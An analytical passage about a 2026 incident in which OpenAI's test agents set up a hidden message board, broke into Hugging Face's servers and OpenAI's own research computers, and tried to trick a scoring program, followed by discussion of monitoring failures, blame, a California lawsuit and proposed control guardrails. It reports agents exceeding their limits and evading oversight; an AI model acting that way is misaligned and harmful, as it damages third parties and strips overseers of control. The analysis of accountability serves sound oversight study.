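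On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, investigators found that somebody or something had taken it over, and OpenAI took it offline. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time, although other staff had already seen the message board.

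The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Many of the agents' runs ended together on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI discovered the attack because of an alarm that its monitoring raised on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. By then, the agents had also gained full access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

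OpenAI arguably had effective control throughout under the international tribunals' definition, which requires only the power to prevent or punish. It lacked effective control in the fuller sense during the attack, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. It was in a similar position to the benefits officer, who could reject any of the 900 files but did not know which were wrong.

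OpenAI says that the system it had in August for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call had an alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI later addressed this problem more directly. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June the test kept running. The company has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

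The agents did not have much control over the result either. They could run commands on Hugging Face's computers, which gave them a good deal of influence, but they never found a general way to trick the scoring program in the period METR studied. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", lost control, though not in the Safety Report's sense, because it regained control within days and later deactivated the main model involved.

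### Who may be to blame

OpenAI's decisions helped cause the break-in, and the company could have decided otherwise. It is less clear what its staff could have foreseen. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and no one could have predicted which website they would attack. But a company that has twice found its agents escaping their limits has reason to expect a third attempt, even if it cannot predict the method.

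California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes this further in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Misleading the public would be wrong even if no one could have foreseen the attack.

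OpenAI comes close to admitting some fault. It says the incident should never have happened and that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

People other than the staff on call on 27 June had chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. The staff on call would be easy to blame because their advice is on record. If they took all the blame, they would be a moral crumple zone, held responsible for other people's decisions as well as their own advice.

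Philosophers who exempt software from blame usually say that it cannot recognise moral reasons. That exemption is less obvious for these agents than for a thermostat, since one agent that declined to join the attack called it "clearly unethical" in a message. This does not refute the philosophers, because a model may produce the right words without understanding them. Even if the agents deserved some blame, that would not excuse the people who ran them.

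### Who must answer

OpenAI has explained a good deal publicly, and it gave METR's team more than 1,000 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. But the investigation was a limited form of accountability. METR and OpenAI agreed that it would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

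The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the model they used. More importantly, in Bovens's terms, OpenAI was giving information to investigators who could judge its agents' conduct but could not impose any consequences on the company.

A court has that power. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share. The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, require the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation.

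According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count many more violations, for example if it found that the company had misled many users. Even so, the court's orders would probably matter more than the penalties, because they could restrict such tests.

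The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state detailed information about all the incidents. But a spokesperson quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, says that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. The spokesperson also says that the suit seems to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may help show which precautions are normal in the industry, but it does not show that they are good enough.

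The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out about the incident. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account says that it found the incident through its own monitoring and then informed Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. This matters for judging control because a company that learns what its agents did from their victim has no working feedback loop of its own.

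### What Burnham's guardrails would secure

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails.

| Guardrail | What it would help to secure | What it leaves open |
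|---|---|---|
| AI does what "we" want, and people can notice faults and intervene | Effective control | Who "we" are |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Information, which control and accountability both need | What happens to a developer that stays silent |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Part of accountability | Who chooses what the experts examine, and who acts on their findings |
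| AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Limits on some people's influence | What to do about people with lawful access who misuse it |

The guardrail about stepping in comes close to defining effective control, since it includes a goal, a way to notice failure and a way to correct it. But stating the aim does not achieve it, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute also said there is no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

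Prompt reporting and independent checks would address weaknesses in the response to the Hugging Face attack. If California's figures are right, the public heard about only a third of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents. Independent experts with a right to examine safeguards would not have had to leave them out, as METR did. But full accountability would also require a body with the power to impose consequences on a developer that failed the check.

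None of the four guardrails settles who has authority. Burnham says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but the guardrails do not give any government the right to halt a test or a training run. They do not cover liability either. They could affect moral responsibility indirectly, because a developer that had agreed to report incidents and submit to checks could not easily claim later that it did not know what others expected.

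The proposal protects least against a gradual loss of influence. Most people could have less and less say in how their country worked even if every AI system obeyed its owner, every developer reported its incidents, and medicine flourished. Burnham's guardrail against bad actors would help against some plotters, but a head of government who used AI to stay in power might share the authority to decide who counts as a bad actor.

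The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could fill one of the largest gaps by specifying who may order a developer to stop a test and who may allow it to restart.
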